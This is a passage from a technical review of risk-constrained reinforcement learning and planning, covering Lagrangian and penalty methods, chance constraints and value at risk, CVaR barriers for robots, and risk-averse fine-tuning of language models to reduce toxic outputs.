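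*P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey) later compared both kinds of method on four Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25. The multiplier method, PPO-Lagrangian, had average costs of 20 and 21 on the two goal tasks and 26 and 41 on the two harder button tasks. CPO earned more reward on all four, but its average costs ranged from 36 to 76. The paper also reports that PPO-Lagrangian's cost looked like a sine wave during training, as expected from the running example.

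### Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization

Belouadah and colleagues designed Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) to bring a policy back within its limit faster. When the average cost is too high, the agent faces an effective price of

λ + α · excess / s²,

where s measures how steeply the average cost responds to changes in the policy. If the response is steep, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. The designer chooses α, the share of the excess that the extra term aims to remove in one update. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for robots that walk, run or swim. The extra term vanishes within the limit, so it doesn't change the optimum, and the theory still predicts a policy on the limit whenever risk pays.

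They compared CSPO with eleven other algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, again with a cost limit of 25. They trained each algorithm five times for 10 million steps. The table gives the return, with the average cost in brackets, for CSPO, PPO-Lagrangian, the barrier method IPO and the exterior penalty of Gao and colleagues.

| Task | CSPO | Multiplier | Barrier | Exterior penalty |
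|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,124 (26.6) | 2,755 (13.9) |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,270 (30.4) | 5,746 (13.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 1,826 (23.8) | 2,102 (10.9) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 186 (27.1) | 1,340 (12.1) |
| Swimmer | 91 (4.8) | 64 (30.5) | 45 (25.6) | 42 (19.2) |
| CarButton | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | 1.13 (34.7) | 0.14 (24.2) |
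| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 27.4 (27.1) | 25.1 (25.2) |
| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.9 (28.6) | 6.4 (24.3) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.4 (27.5) | 20.2 (24.6) |

As the theory predicts, average cost with the multiplier was near the limit, within 3 units of it on every task except Swimmer. It was over the limit on four of the nine tasks. The barrier method exceeded the limit on eight tasks, even though a barrier should leave a margin. This may be because it can't guide policies that start outside the limit.

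CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks. Its costs on Ant and the four navigation tasks were again close to the limit, between 23.4 and 24.5. On the other four tasks it stayed well below the limit, usually without earning less reward than the methods in the table. One exception is HalfCheetah, where another algorithm, FOCOPS, earned a higher reward of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3.

CSPO also recovered from violations faster than the plain multiplier. After the average cost rose above the limit, the plain multiplier took 5 to 26 epochs to bring it back, depending on the task, and CSPO took 2 to 8. But APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method that doesn't adjust for steepness, took 3 to 5, so most of the improvement may come from the squared excess, which both methods use.

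In these measurements, an epoch counts as safe if its average episode cost is at most 25. An epoch has 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes of a navigation task, so it can count as safe even if one episode has a very high cost, as long as the others have low costs.

### Reshaping the penalty near the limit

Several researchers have changed the hinge's shape near the limit to make training steadier. Gao and colleagues use a linear penalty for small violations, a squared one for large violations, and a mixture in between. They switch away from the linear penalty when the rescaled excess reaches 0.5, above which the squared penalty is steeper. On one navigation task, the combination did better than either shape alone.

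In practice, they also smooth the penalty's bend at the limit, so the penalty starts slightly below the limit. This may explain why their method stopped at about half of the permitted cost on four of the robots in Belouadah and colleagues' comparison. On Ant and Humanoid, its returns were 15% and 12% lower than CSPO's, which suggests it was too cautious.

In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey extend the penalty below zero, so that the agent earns a bonus for slack. The bonus levels off deep inside the limit to keep the agent from pursuing slack at the expense of its task. A parameter, also called α, sets how large the bonus can grow. In the running example, the agent would stop at x = 1 − α · log λ. When λ is 20, it would stop at 0.70 if α is 0.1 and do nothing if α is 0.5.

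Hazra and colleagues present a theorem that any large enough penalty multiplier preserves the constrained optimum, but in the running example only a multiplier of exactly 1 does. Their experiments fit the formula better than the theorem. On two simulated robots, α = 0.1 earned more reward than α = 0.5 but led to frequent constraint violations.

Dey and colleagues replace the hinge with a smooth curve whose slope is λ/(1 + e^(−β(x − 1))) in the running example. A larger β makes the bend sharper. With λ fixed at 20, the agent would stop at 0.71 if β is 10 and at 0.97 if β is 100. A hinge applied to each outcome would create the same margin if the noise were bell-shaped with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β. Because the designer chooses β, the margin need not match the real noise.

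The method also adjusts the penalty weight after each round, as a multiplier does. This removes the margin, because the weight stops changing only when the average cost equals the limit. In the running example, the weight settles at 2 and the agent returns to x = 1.

The experiments show the same tendency to stay close to the limit. Dey and colleagues trained each method three times on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25 and tested the policies over 128 episodes. On two running tasks, policies trained with the smoothed hinge stayed far below the limit. The table covers the other six tasks and compares the smoothed hinge with P3O, which uses a plain hinge with a fixed penalty weight. The last column estimates how much the cost varied between episodes, based on the reported 95% confidence intervals and assuming they were calculated in the usual way.

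| Task | Plain hinge: reward (cost) | Smoothed hinge: reward (cost) | Standard deviation of episode cost, smoothed hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 527 (17) | 1,275 (25) | 6 |
| BallCircle | 575 (22) | 728 (25) | 8 |
| CarGoal | 10 (19) | 15 (22) | 8 |
| CarButton | −1.9 (23) | −0.2 (24) | 15 |
| PointButton | 1.1 (17) | 3.8 (24) | 16 |
| PointGoal | 6.2 (28) | 12 (27) | 17 |

The smoothed hinge earned more reward on all six tasks, mostly by incurring more of the permitted cost. The plain hinge stayed further inside the cost limit than the exact-penalty theorem predicts, perhaps because its high fixed penalty weight magnified training errors. The two methods differ in both the shape and the weight of the penalty, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

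On CarButton, the smoothed hinge met the limit with an average cost of 24. But the standard deviation was 15, so if costs were roughly normally distributed, about 47% of episodes would exceed the limit and one in twenty would have a cost above 48, nearly twice the limit.

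## Limits on the probability of failure in robot planning and finance

A chance constraint limits how often an agent may fail. For a cost C and a limit d, it requires

P(C > d) ≤ α,

where α is the probability of violation that the designer permits. A hinge penalty puts a price on violations and leaves their frequency to the agent. A chance constraint caps their frequency and puts no price on them.

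Banks use the same rule as a limit on value at risk, or VaR. VaR at level α is the smallest threshold t that the cost C exceeds with probability at most α. If a bank's VaR at 1% is $10 million, its chance of losing more than $10 million is at most 1%. By this definition, VaR is at or below d exactly when P(C > d) ≤ α, so a chance constraint is a limit on VaR. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of risk measures for robots, restates chance constraints as limits on VaR.

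In the running example, normal noise exceeds 0.16 in 5% of runs, so the VaR at 5% is x + 0.16. An agent with a chance constraint that allows violations in at most 5% of runs therefore stops at x ≈ 0.84. An agent with a hinge penalty of slope 20 on each outcome stops at the same point. If the reward per unit of x rises, the agent with the hinge penalty violates the threshold more often, while the agent with the chance constraint stays at 0.84 however large the reward is.

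### Slight overshoots and disasters

The rules differ more when the agent can choose among gambles. Suppose it has two options, and the limit on cost is again 1.

| Option | Reward | Cost in 95% of runs | Cost in the other 5% | Net score with a hinge price of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.9 | 100 | −98.09 |

Both options have a VaR of 0.9 and meet the 5% limit, so the agent with the chance constraint picks B for an extra 0.01 of reward, and would do so even if the harm from the disaster were a million. The hinge penalty grows with the size of the excess, so it makes B far worse than A. The chance constraint can also be too strict. If option A exceeded the harm threshold in 6% of runs, the agent could not choose it, even if each excess were tiny.

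If violations earn reward, the agent will violate the limit as often as it is allowed to, in the situations where violations earn the most. Suppose that a robot meets one of 20 equally likely situations on each run. In 19 of them, it can gain 0.1 by exceeding the limit by 0.001. In the last, it can gain 0.2 by exceeding the limit by 10. A 5% cap on the probability of violation allows violations in only one situation, so the robot chooses the last. With a hinge penalty of 20 per unit of excess, it would accept all 19 small violations, which carry a penalty of 0.02 each, and refuse the large one, which carries a penalty of 200. It would violate the limit in 95% of runs, but its average excess would be about 500 times smaller than under the cap.

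### Investors under a VaR limit

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, found the same behavior in investment. In their model, an investor under a VaR limit can lose more in the worst states of the economy than an investor with no limit.

The investor starts with a fixed amount of wealth, values each additional dollar less than the last, and can trade continuously. The market is complete, meaning the investor can buy any pattern of payoffs across future states of the economy that the starting wealth can cover. The limit applies to wealth on one future date, when the probability that it is below a set floor must be at most α.

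Suppose an investor with $100 has logarithmic utility, the interest rate is zero, and the economy has three possible states. The limit allows a 5% chance of ending with less than $90.

| State | Probability | Price today of $1 paid only in that state | Wealth with no limit | Wealth with the VaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good times | 70% | $0.59 | $119 | $114 |
| Slump | 25% | $0.31 | $80 | $90 |
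| Crash | 5% | $0.10 | $50 | $48 |

A dollar paid only in a crash costs 10 cents, twice its expected value of 5 cents, because wealth is scarce then. A dollar paid only in good times costs less than its expected value. Even with no limit, the investor therefore buys less wealth for the crash than for any other outcome.

Without the limit, this investor would have a 30% chance of ending below $90. To comply, the investor must raise wealth to $90 in states with a total probability of at least 25%. This costs 12.5 cents per percentage point of probability in the slump and 80 cents in the crash, so the investor insures only against the slump. The investor pays for the insurance, which costs about $3, by buying less wealth for the other two states. Wealth in the crash falls from $50 to $48, so the shortfall below the $90 floor grows by 5%.

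Basak and Shapiro prove that when the limit affects the investor's choice, the uninsured states are the worst ones and have a total probability of exactly α. This holds for any starting wealth and any utility function of the kind they assume. They also prove that expected extreme losses are at least as large with the limit as without it, for a common family of utility functions and when the interest rate and the reward for bearing risk are constant.

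In the calculated cases, losses in the worst states under the VaR limit were worth only 1% to 10% more than the unrestricted investor's. They were often two to ten times as large as losses under a limit on the present value of expected losses, although that ratio depends on how tight the second limit is.

The VaR limit can also encourage risk-taking before the final date. When the economy is doing badly but the investor could still reach the floor, they may hold more stocks than an unrestricted investor would. A large gain would bring wealth up to the floor, and the limit does not penalize falling further below it.

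### Limits that apply every day

The main reply to Basak and Shapiro is that banks recalculate VaR regularly instead of setting one limit for a distant date. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (Cuoco, He and Isaenko, 2008) models a trader whose VaR limit is continually re-evaluated. This trader always takes less risk than an unrestricted one and has a lower chance of extreme losses.

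*The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) uses a similar model that helps explain the difference. At every moment, a risk manager estimates the possible loss over a short period, assuming that the trader's position stays fixed. If the trader holds only an ordinary risky asset, the estimated loss follows a normal distribution. A strict enough VaR limit then caps the size of the position, much as it caps the level x in the running example. Basak and Shapiro's investor, by contrast, can choose the shape of the distribution of final wealth and move losses into the states that the limit ignores. However, Basak and Shapiro report that many of their results also hold when the limit applies repeatedly, so repetition alone may not solve the problem.

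Armstrong and colleagues study traders who care little about extreme losses, for example because they share in profits but do not have to cover disastrous losses. Earlier work had shown that a VaR limit on final wealth does not restrain such traders, because they can build a position that almost always pays a small amount and very rarely loses an enormous one. A continually updated limit restrains them if it is strict enough relative to the asset's return and volatility. But Armstrong and colleagues argue that this kind of limit could also fail if the traders can buy and sell derivatives, which would let them keep renewing such positions.

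*Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) suggests limiting an average of losses in which large losses count for more than their size alone would imply. In the paper's model, this limit reduces what traders with S-shaped utility can gain from extreme risks, even if the extra weight on large losses is modest.

*Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden price jumps to the market model and finds that they ease the problem by pushing an investor with a VaR limit toward insuring against all losses below the floor. It also finds that an investor who underestimates the jumps will fail to meet the limit.

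### Dividing a failure budget over time

A robot can hit an obstacle at any point in a trip, so a designer usually wants to limit the chance of any collision over the whole trip. Limiting the chance at each step is not enough. If the chance of collision is 5% at each of 20 steps and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one collision is 64%.

The chance of at least one collision is hard to calculate because it depends on how the errors at different steps are related. Many planners instead use Boole's inequality, under which the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. The planner sets a limit on the total chance of failure, such as 5%, and divides it among the steps. It then converts each step's share into a safety margin. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) is a recent example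 of this approach.

Adding up the risks counts a run several times if it violates the limit at several steps, which can make the planner more cautious. In the running example, suppose the robot must stay within the limit at every step and the planner divides a 5% budget equally among the steps.

| Steps | Share per step | Level x | Actual risk if errors are independent | Actual risk if the error is the same at every step |
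|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.84 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.72 | 4.9% | 0.25% |
| 200 | 0.025% | 0.65 | 4.9% | 0.025% |
| 2,000 | 0.0025% | 0.59 | 4.9% | 0.0025% |

If the errors are independent, the sum is close to the true risk. If the robot has misjudged its speed by the same amount throughout the trip, all the violations happen in the same runs. The robot could then stay at 0.84 and still meet the 5% limit, however many steps the planner checks. Real errors usually fall between these extremes, because a robot that has drifted off course will probably still be off course a moment later.

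Checking more steps can therefore make the robot slower even though the trip is no more dangerous. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, warn that with enough steps the planner may find no permitted route. Checking too few steps can miss violations. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) tested planners that checked only at separate time steps and found violations between those steps. In the most constrained environment, none of these planners' plans satisfied the chance constraint throughout.

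A planner can recover some reward by dividing its risk budget unequally. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) gives the example of a racing car, which saves more time by taking a risk at a corner than by taking the same risk on a straight. The planner should therefore use more of the budget at the corner. This is efficient if all crashes are equally bad, but the planner would do the same if crashes at the corner were much worse.

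*Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) uses an equal division because it is simpler to compute, even though it is more cautious.

How the risk budget is divided among steps can also change how often the robot actually fails. In a simulation in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), a planner chose one constant input for four steps. When it allowed more risk at later steps, the average input was 0.349 and the average violation rate was 1.7%. When it allowed less risk at later steps, with the same total budget, the average input was 0.237 and the average violation rate was 0.25%.

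When a planner adds up the risk of every step, a vehicle that has entered an unsafe area can still lower the total by leaving. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) instead calculates the best policy without Boole's inequality and applies it to a simulated vehicle near a restricted area. Once the vehicle had entered the area, it kept driving through it, because the run already counted as a failure and leaving would not change that.

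### A comparison with limits on the tail average

Lew and colleagues compared a chance constraint, which is equivalent to a limit on VaR, with a limit on CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. CVaR is never lower than VaR, so the CVaR limit is stricter for the same α.

In one task, a simulated drone carried a load of unknown mass past three obstacles of uncertain shape. In the other, a car had to keep its distance from a pedestrian whose behavior was uncertain. The CVaR planner used 50 random samples of the uncertain quantities and applied its limit to the worst moment of each sampled trip. The chance-constrained planner used Boole's inequality, chose the best division of the budget, and approximated the uncertainty with normal distributions. Lew and colleagues tested the plans on 10,000 new samples. The table gives the median violation rate over 30 repetitions and,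 in brackets, the control effort, which the planners tried to minimize.

| Task | Permitted α | Chance constraint | CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 5% | 1.3% (69.9) | 2.1% (76.6) |
| Drone | 10% | 2.3% (61.8) | 5.6% (54.0) |
| Drone | 20% | 3.9% (54.5) | 8.4% (48.3) |
| Drone | 30% | 6.0% (50.7) | 11.7% (46.0) |
| Car | 1% | 0.0% (60.2) | 0.2% (56.3) |
| Car | 2% | 0.0% (58.1) | 0.3% (56.1) |
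| Car | 5% | 0.3% (55.0) | 0.8% (53.5) |
| Car | 10% | 1.2% (52.5) | 3.1% (50.9) |

Both planners stayed within the permitted violation rate. A planner that ignored uncertainty used much less effort but violated the limit in 74% of drone flights and 53% of car trips.

The chance-constrained planner was more cautious, although its limit is looser in theory. In the drone task, it violated the constraint only a fifth to a quarter as often as its limit allowed. It also used more effort in every setting except the drone task at 5%, where it had fewer violations and used less effort. Lew and colleagues attribute its caution to Boole's inequality and the normal approximation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint's shape. They also don't report how severe the planner's violations were, so the results can't show whether it ignored the severity of rare failures.

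A practical reason to prefer CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, is that it changes more smoothly than a violation rate when the route changes. A planner can estimate a violation rate by counting the samples that fail, but a small change to the route usually leaves the count unchanged, so the planner can't use it to work out which way to adjust.

### A choice that no fixed penalty reproduces

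If a designer replaces a chance constraint with a fixed penalty for failure, there may be no penalty that makes the agent choose the best permitted action. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) gives a small example. The agent chooses one of three actions, and the permitted chance of failure is 0.004 times the expected reward, so a more rewarding action may carry more risk. The second action is the best one permitted. With a penalty below 125, the agent picks the third action, which is too risky. With a penalty above 125, it picks the first. At exactly 125, the first and third actions tie, and no penalty leads the agent to pick the second.

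The following numbers have the same switching point. The last three columns give each action's reward minus M times its chance of failure.

| Action | Reward | Chance of failure | Permitted chance | Score, M = 100 | M = 125 | M = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0% | 4% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 15 | 5% | 6% | 10 | 8.75 | 7.5 |
| Third | 60 | 40% | 24% | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The second action beats the first only if the penalty is below 100, and beats the third only if the penalty is above about 129, so no penalty makes it the best of the three. A designer who kept raising the penalty until the agent was safe enough would end up with the first action and lose a third of the available reward. The result is the same if the permitted chance of failure is always 5%.

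The difficulty arises only if the agent must commit to one action. If it could choose at random, it could take the third action one time in eight and the first action otherwise. It would also fail 5% of the time, and it would earn 16.25 on average, more than with the second action. But, as in Massiani and colleagues' example, no fixed penalty would give the agent a reason to choose those odds. Ayton and Williams prefer plans without randomness because they are easier to interpret and repeat.

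Their algorithm, Vulcan, enforces the constraint directly. It rejects any sequence of actions whose risk is too high for its reward, using a test that guarantees a fully explored plan meets the overall limit. The test is stricter than necessary, which reduced reward by a few percent on average in their experiments.

### When counting failures is enough

Chance constraints work well when all failures are about equally bad. If every failure causes the same harm K, the expected harm is K times the chance of failure, so limiting one also limits the other. Ayton and Williams treat every failure this way, as a disaster that ends the mission. One of their examples is an underwater vehicle exploring Jupiter's moon Europa, where a collision could end the mission.

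A chance constraint is also easy to state, because the designer can set a rule such as "at most one collision in 1,000 trips" without deciding how much travel time a collision is worth.

An auditor can check the rule by counting violations, without measuring how bad each one was. If the trials are independent and represent real use, 59 trials without a violation are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 such trials. Average harm is harder to audit, because a disaster too rare to appear in the trials could account for most of the average. Armstrong and Brigo describe a continuing debate in finance over whether VaR is easier than CVaR to check against actual losses.

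Auditors need to check the whole system, because VaR can understate the risk of a combination. Suppose two machines each have an independent 4% chance of failing. Each meets a 5% limit on its own, but the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%. To keep the combined chance within 5%, the designer could divide that 5% between the machines, as planners divide a limit among time steps.

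## CVaR objectives for robots and language models

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at tail fraction α is the average cost over the worst α of outcomes, so it depends on both how often the cost is high and how high it gets. If α is 5%, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes. If α is 100%, it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible cost.

Options A and B from the discussion of chance constraints both have a cost of 0.9 in 95% of runs, so both meet a 5% chance constraint with a limit of 1. But their CVaRs at 5% are 1.1 for A and 100 for B, so a CVaR limit of 1 rules out both. At α = 10%, the worst tenth of runs averages 1.0 for A, which just meets the limit, and 50.45 for B.

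### A hinge that finds its own threshold

Computing CVaR seems to require finding the worst outcomes first. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that a single minimization does both jobs:

CVaR(C) = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[max(0, C − t)] }.

The second term is a hinge penalty with a slope of 1/α that starts at a threshold t. Raising t by a tiny amount h adds h to the first term. It also reduces the excess by h in every run whose cost C exceeds t, which lowers the second term by h · P(C > t)/α. The two changes cancel when P(C > t) = α, so the best threshold is the VaR. At that threshold, the second term is the average excess over the VaR among the worst fraction α of outcomes. Adding the VaR gives the average cost of those outcomes, which is the CVaR.

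By the same arithmetic, a hinge penalty with a coefficient of 20 makes the agent in the running example violate the limit in 5% of runs. In that example, the hinge starts at the limit and the agent adjusts its level, whereas the CVaR formula takes the level as given and adjusts where the hinge starts.

For normal noise, the worst 5% of outcomes average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. In the running example, the CVaR at 5% is therefore x + 0.206, and a limit of 1 stops the agent at x ≈ 0.79, compared with 0.84 under the 5% chance constraint.

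| Tail fraction α | Level with a chance constraint | Level with a CVaR limit | Chance of violation with the CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 21% |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 8.1% |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.4% |

If the designer uses CVaR as a weighted penalty instead of a limit, the running example has no sensible optimum. Raising x by 0.1 raises every cost by 0.1, so the CVaR rises by 0.1. With a weight below 1, the agent keeps raising x forever, and with a weight above 1 it does nothing. A CVaR penalty makes an agent averse to spread, but it doesn't set a limit.

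### What CVaR leaves out

CVaR doesn't depend on costs outside the tail. If two robots have the same costs in their worst 5% of runs, their CVaRs at that level are equal, even if every other run has a cost of 0.2 for one robot and 0.9 for the other. A designer who cares about ordinary runs has to include them in the objective separately.

CVaR is a plain average of the losses in the tail, because the hinge is a straight line beyond the threshold. Suppose 50 runs in 1,000 go badly. In one design, each of the 50 has a loss of 10. In another, 49 have a loss of 2 and one has a loss of 402. Both designs have a CVaR of 10 at the 5% level, so an agent that minimizes CVaR is indifferent between them.

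CVaR passes the test for tail blindness. If one run in a thousand carries a large extra cost K, the CVaR at 5% rises by about K/50, so a disaster ten times as bad adds about ten times as much. But this holds only if the agent knows the probabilities. An agent that estimates CVaR from 10,000 practice runs has only a 1% chance of seeing a disaster that occurs once in a million runs. If it doesn't see the disaster, its estimate is the same whether the disaster's cost is 10 or a billion.

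Many safety measures record only whether a run failed. Suppose a failure has a cost of 1, a success has a cost of 0, and the chance of failure is p. If p is below α, the worst fraction α of runs includes all the failures and some successes, and the CVaR is p/α. Otherwise the CVaR is 1. A CVaR limit of d, with d between 0 and 1, therefore requires p to be at most α·d. With α = 5% and d = 0.2, the agent may fail in at most 1% of runs. This is a chance constraint with a stricter limit on p, so CVaR helps a designer only if the cost measures severity.

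### Learning from the worst runs

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, describe the standard way to train an agent on CVaR, called a CVaR policy gradient. In terms of costs, each round has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy many times, and the algorithm records the cost of each run.
2. The algorithm finds the cost that separates the worst α of runs from the rest. This is an estimate of the VaR.
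3. It discards the other runs and weights each remaining run by how far its cost exceeds the threshold.
4. It adjusts the policy to make the actions in the weighted runs less likely.

With α = 5%, the algorithm throws away 950 of every 1,000 runs. The 50 that remain give a noisy estimate of how to improve, so training is slow.

The method can also fail to learn from successful runs. Suppose an untrained robot crashes in half of its runs and every crash gets a penalty of 1. The worst 5% of runs are all crashes, so the threshold is 1 and no run exceeds it. Every weight is then zero, and the policy doesn't change. The algorithm discards the successful runs, even though they may already show a way to avoid crashing.

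CeSoR, an algorithm Greenberg and colleagues published in 2022, addresses both problems. As Chaudhary and colleagues describe it, CeSoR narrows the tail fraction gradually, so the agent learns what works before it concentrates on the worst cases. It also trains the agent more often in difficult conditions, so it discards fewer runs.

### CVaR barriers in crowds

An ordinary control barrier function limits how fast a robot's slack may shrink, but no command can guarantee that the robot stays within this limit under normally distributed noise. A CVaR barrier function instead requires the average slack after the next step, taken over the worst fraction α of outcomes, to be at least a fixed share 1 − γ of the current slack.

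In the earlier example of a robot and a wall, suppose that the robot moves a distance u in each time step and that normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to its position. For α = 5%, the condition becomes

u ≤ γ · slack − 2.06σ.

The CVaR barrier works like an ordinary barrier with an allowance for disturbances, and α sets the size of the allowance. If σ is 1 cm and γ is 0.1, the robot may not advance once it is within 21 cm of the limit. That distance grows to 27 cm for α = 1% and shrinks to 8 cm for α = 50%.

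A safety margin that causes no trouble beside one wall can rule out every command when a robot is in a crowd. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore adjusts the tail fraction α at every step. The filter starts with α close to zero and raises it only until some command is permitted, up to a maximum. The robot also keeps up to 41% more than the usual safety distance from obstacles on a collision course with it.

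Wang and colleagues simulated a robot among five moving obstacles that did not avoid it, in 120 different arrangements. The table separates the effects of the adjustable tail fraction and the larger distance. If the filter finds no permitted command, the run counts as a failure but not as a collision.

| Tail fraction | Safety distance | Reached goal | Collided | Always had a permitted command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
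| 1% | fixed | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 99% | fixed | 57.5% | 10.8% | 68.3% |
| Adjustable | fixed | 85.9% | 13.3% | 100% |
| 1% | adjustable | 68.1% | 0.7% | 68.9% |
| 99% | adjustable | 74.1% | 5.2% | 79.3% |
| Adjustable | adjustable | 91.7% | 5.8% | 100% |

A fixed 1% tail fraction with a fixed distance was so cautious that it almost never produced a usable plan. The adjustable tail fraction solved this problem. With the adjustable distance, it raised the success rate from 68.1% to 91.7% compared with the fixed 1%, but it also raised the collision rate from 0.7% to 5.8%. Some of the extra collisions may have come from runs that would not have finished under the stricter filter. CrowdNav++, a navigation system trained by reinforcement learning, reached the goal in 83.3% of runs and collided in the other 16.7%.

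The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It depends on the maximum tail fraction, which Wang and colleagues set to the equivalent of 50%, so it allows up to a 50% chance of violating the safety distance at any one step.

*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) describes a controller for self-driving cars that uses an ordinary barrier filter most of the time and switches to a more cautious CVaR barrier when the car's safety margin has been eroding. The controller counts a step as bad if the car's command satisfies the barrier condition by less than a margin δ. In one version, it switches once M of the last W steps are bad.

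Chang and colleagues prove how large a shortfall this rule can tolerate. Suppose the window is ten steps long and the barrier requires the car to keep at least 90% of its slack at each step. If two steps miss the barrier condition, each can miss it by up to 2.4δ and the car will still be within the limit at the end of the window, but if five steps miss it, the most each can miss by is 0.59δ.

They tested the controller in 1,500 simulated runs in which a car met pedestrians. In the hardest case, with pedestrian positions uncertain by 5 m, 94% to 96% of 300 runs succeeded without a collision. The car strayed 3.2 to 3.6 m from its route on average, less than with any other method tested.

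### Planning for the worst futures

A safety filter that looks one step ahead can let a robot enter a gap that is about to close. *RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) tries to prevent this by using CVaR in the robot's planner. The planner simulates many short futures in which the nearby obstacles stop, speed up, give way or behave aggressively. It scores each possible command by the robot's average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of the risk. A separate safety filter then checks the chosen command.

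Han and Zhu tested the planner in 60 simulated runs through bottlenecks with moving obstacles.

| Planner | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of risk, with safety filter | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average risk, with safety filter | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| CVaR of risk, no safety filter | 18.3% | 46.7% | 35.0% |

The safety filter made far more difference than CVaR. With the filter, replacing CVaR with average risk changed the outcome of one run in 60. Without it, the CVaR planner failed in more than four runs in five, which fits the earlier point that a CVaR penalty contains no limit of its own. The full planner was slow, taking about half a second to choose each command. Simulated versions of two established planners, DWA and TEB, never reached the goal in these bottlenecks, but on a public benchmark the real DWA and TEB succeeded more often than Han and Zhu's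 planner.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to a reference model. Ordinary RLHF maximizes the average score, so many excellent responses can make up for a few toxic ones. Chaudhary and colleagues changed the procedure to train on the worst responses.

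In each round of the main experiments, the model generates 128 responses. For the first 30 rounds, the algorithm trains on all of them, as in ordinary RLHF. It then drops more of the high-scoring responses each round until only the lowest-scoring fraction α remains. In the movie review task, α was 40% and training lasted 194 rounds, but only the last ten used just the worst 40% of responses. This gradual schedule, adapted from Greenberg and colleagues, gives the model time to learn what a good response looks like.

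Chaudhary and colleagues used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The models had to complete negative movie reviews in a positive way, or continue toxic comments and web text without toxicity. Each table cell gives the result for ordinary RLHF, then for risk-averse training. The tail score is the average score on the most negative or toxic prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of positive or non-toxic texts, so lower is better.

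| Task and model | Average score | Tail score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-2 | – | −1.16 → −0.44 | 44.3 → 47.4 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J | 1.01 → 1.24 | −1.51 → −1.11 | 22.1 → 23.0 |
| Online comments, GPT-2 | – | 1.69 → 2.06 | – |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 4.29 → 4.58 | 2.44 → 2.83 | 147 → 155 |

Risk-averse training raised every tail score and increased perplexity by 4% to 7%. The variety of words and phrases hardly changed. The evidence is strongest for online comments, where the gain was many times larger than the variation between three training runs. For movie reviews with GPT-2, the scores varied so much between runs that the gain is uncertain. The GPT-J and web text figures each come from one run.

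Risk-averse training also raised the average score in both cases with data. This is surprising because ordinary RLHF maximizes the average score minus the KL penalty. Another method can beat its average only if it moves further from the reference model or if ordinary training stopped short of its optimum. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to more aggressive changes to the model, which supports the first explanation. If so, some of the improvement in the tail may also come from larger changes to the model rather than from the focus on bad responses. A comparison at equal distance from the reference model would test this.

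The tail scores measure how well a model handles difficult prompts on average, so they also don't show how bad its worst response to a given prompt might be.

### One model with an adjustable tail fraction

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead apply CVaR to each prompt's responses and then average over prompts. Their model also accepts the tail fraction as an input, so an operator can ask for more caution in medical advice than in fiction without training a second model.

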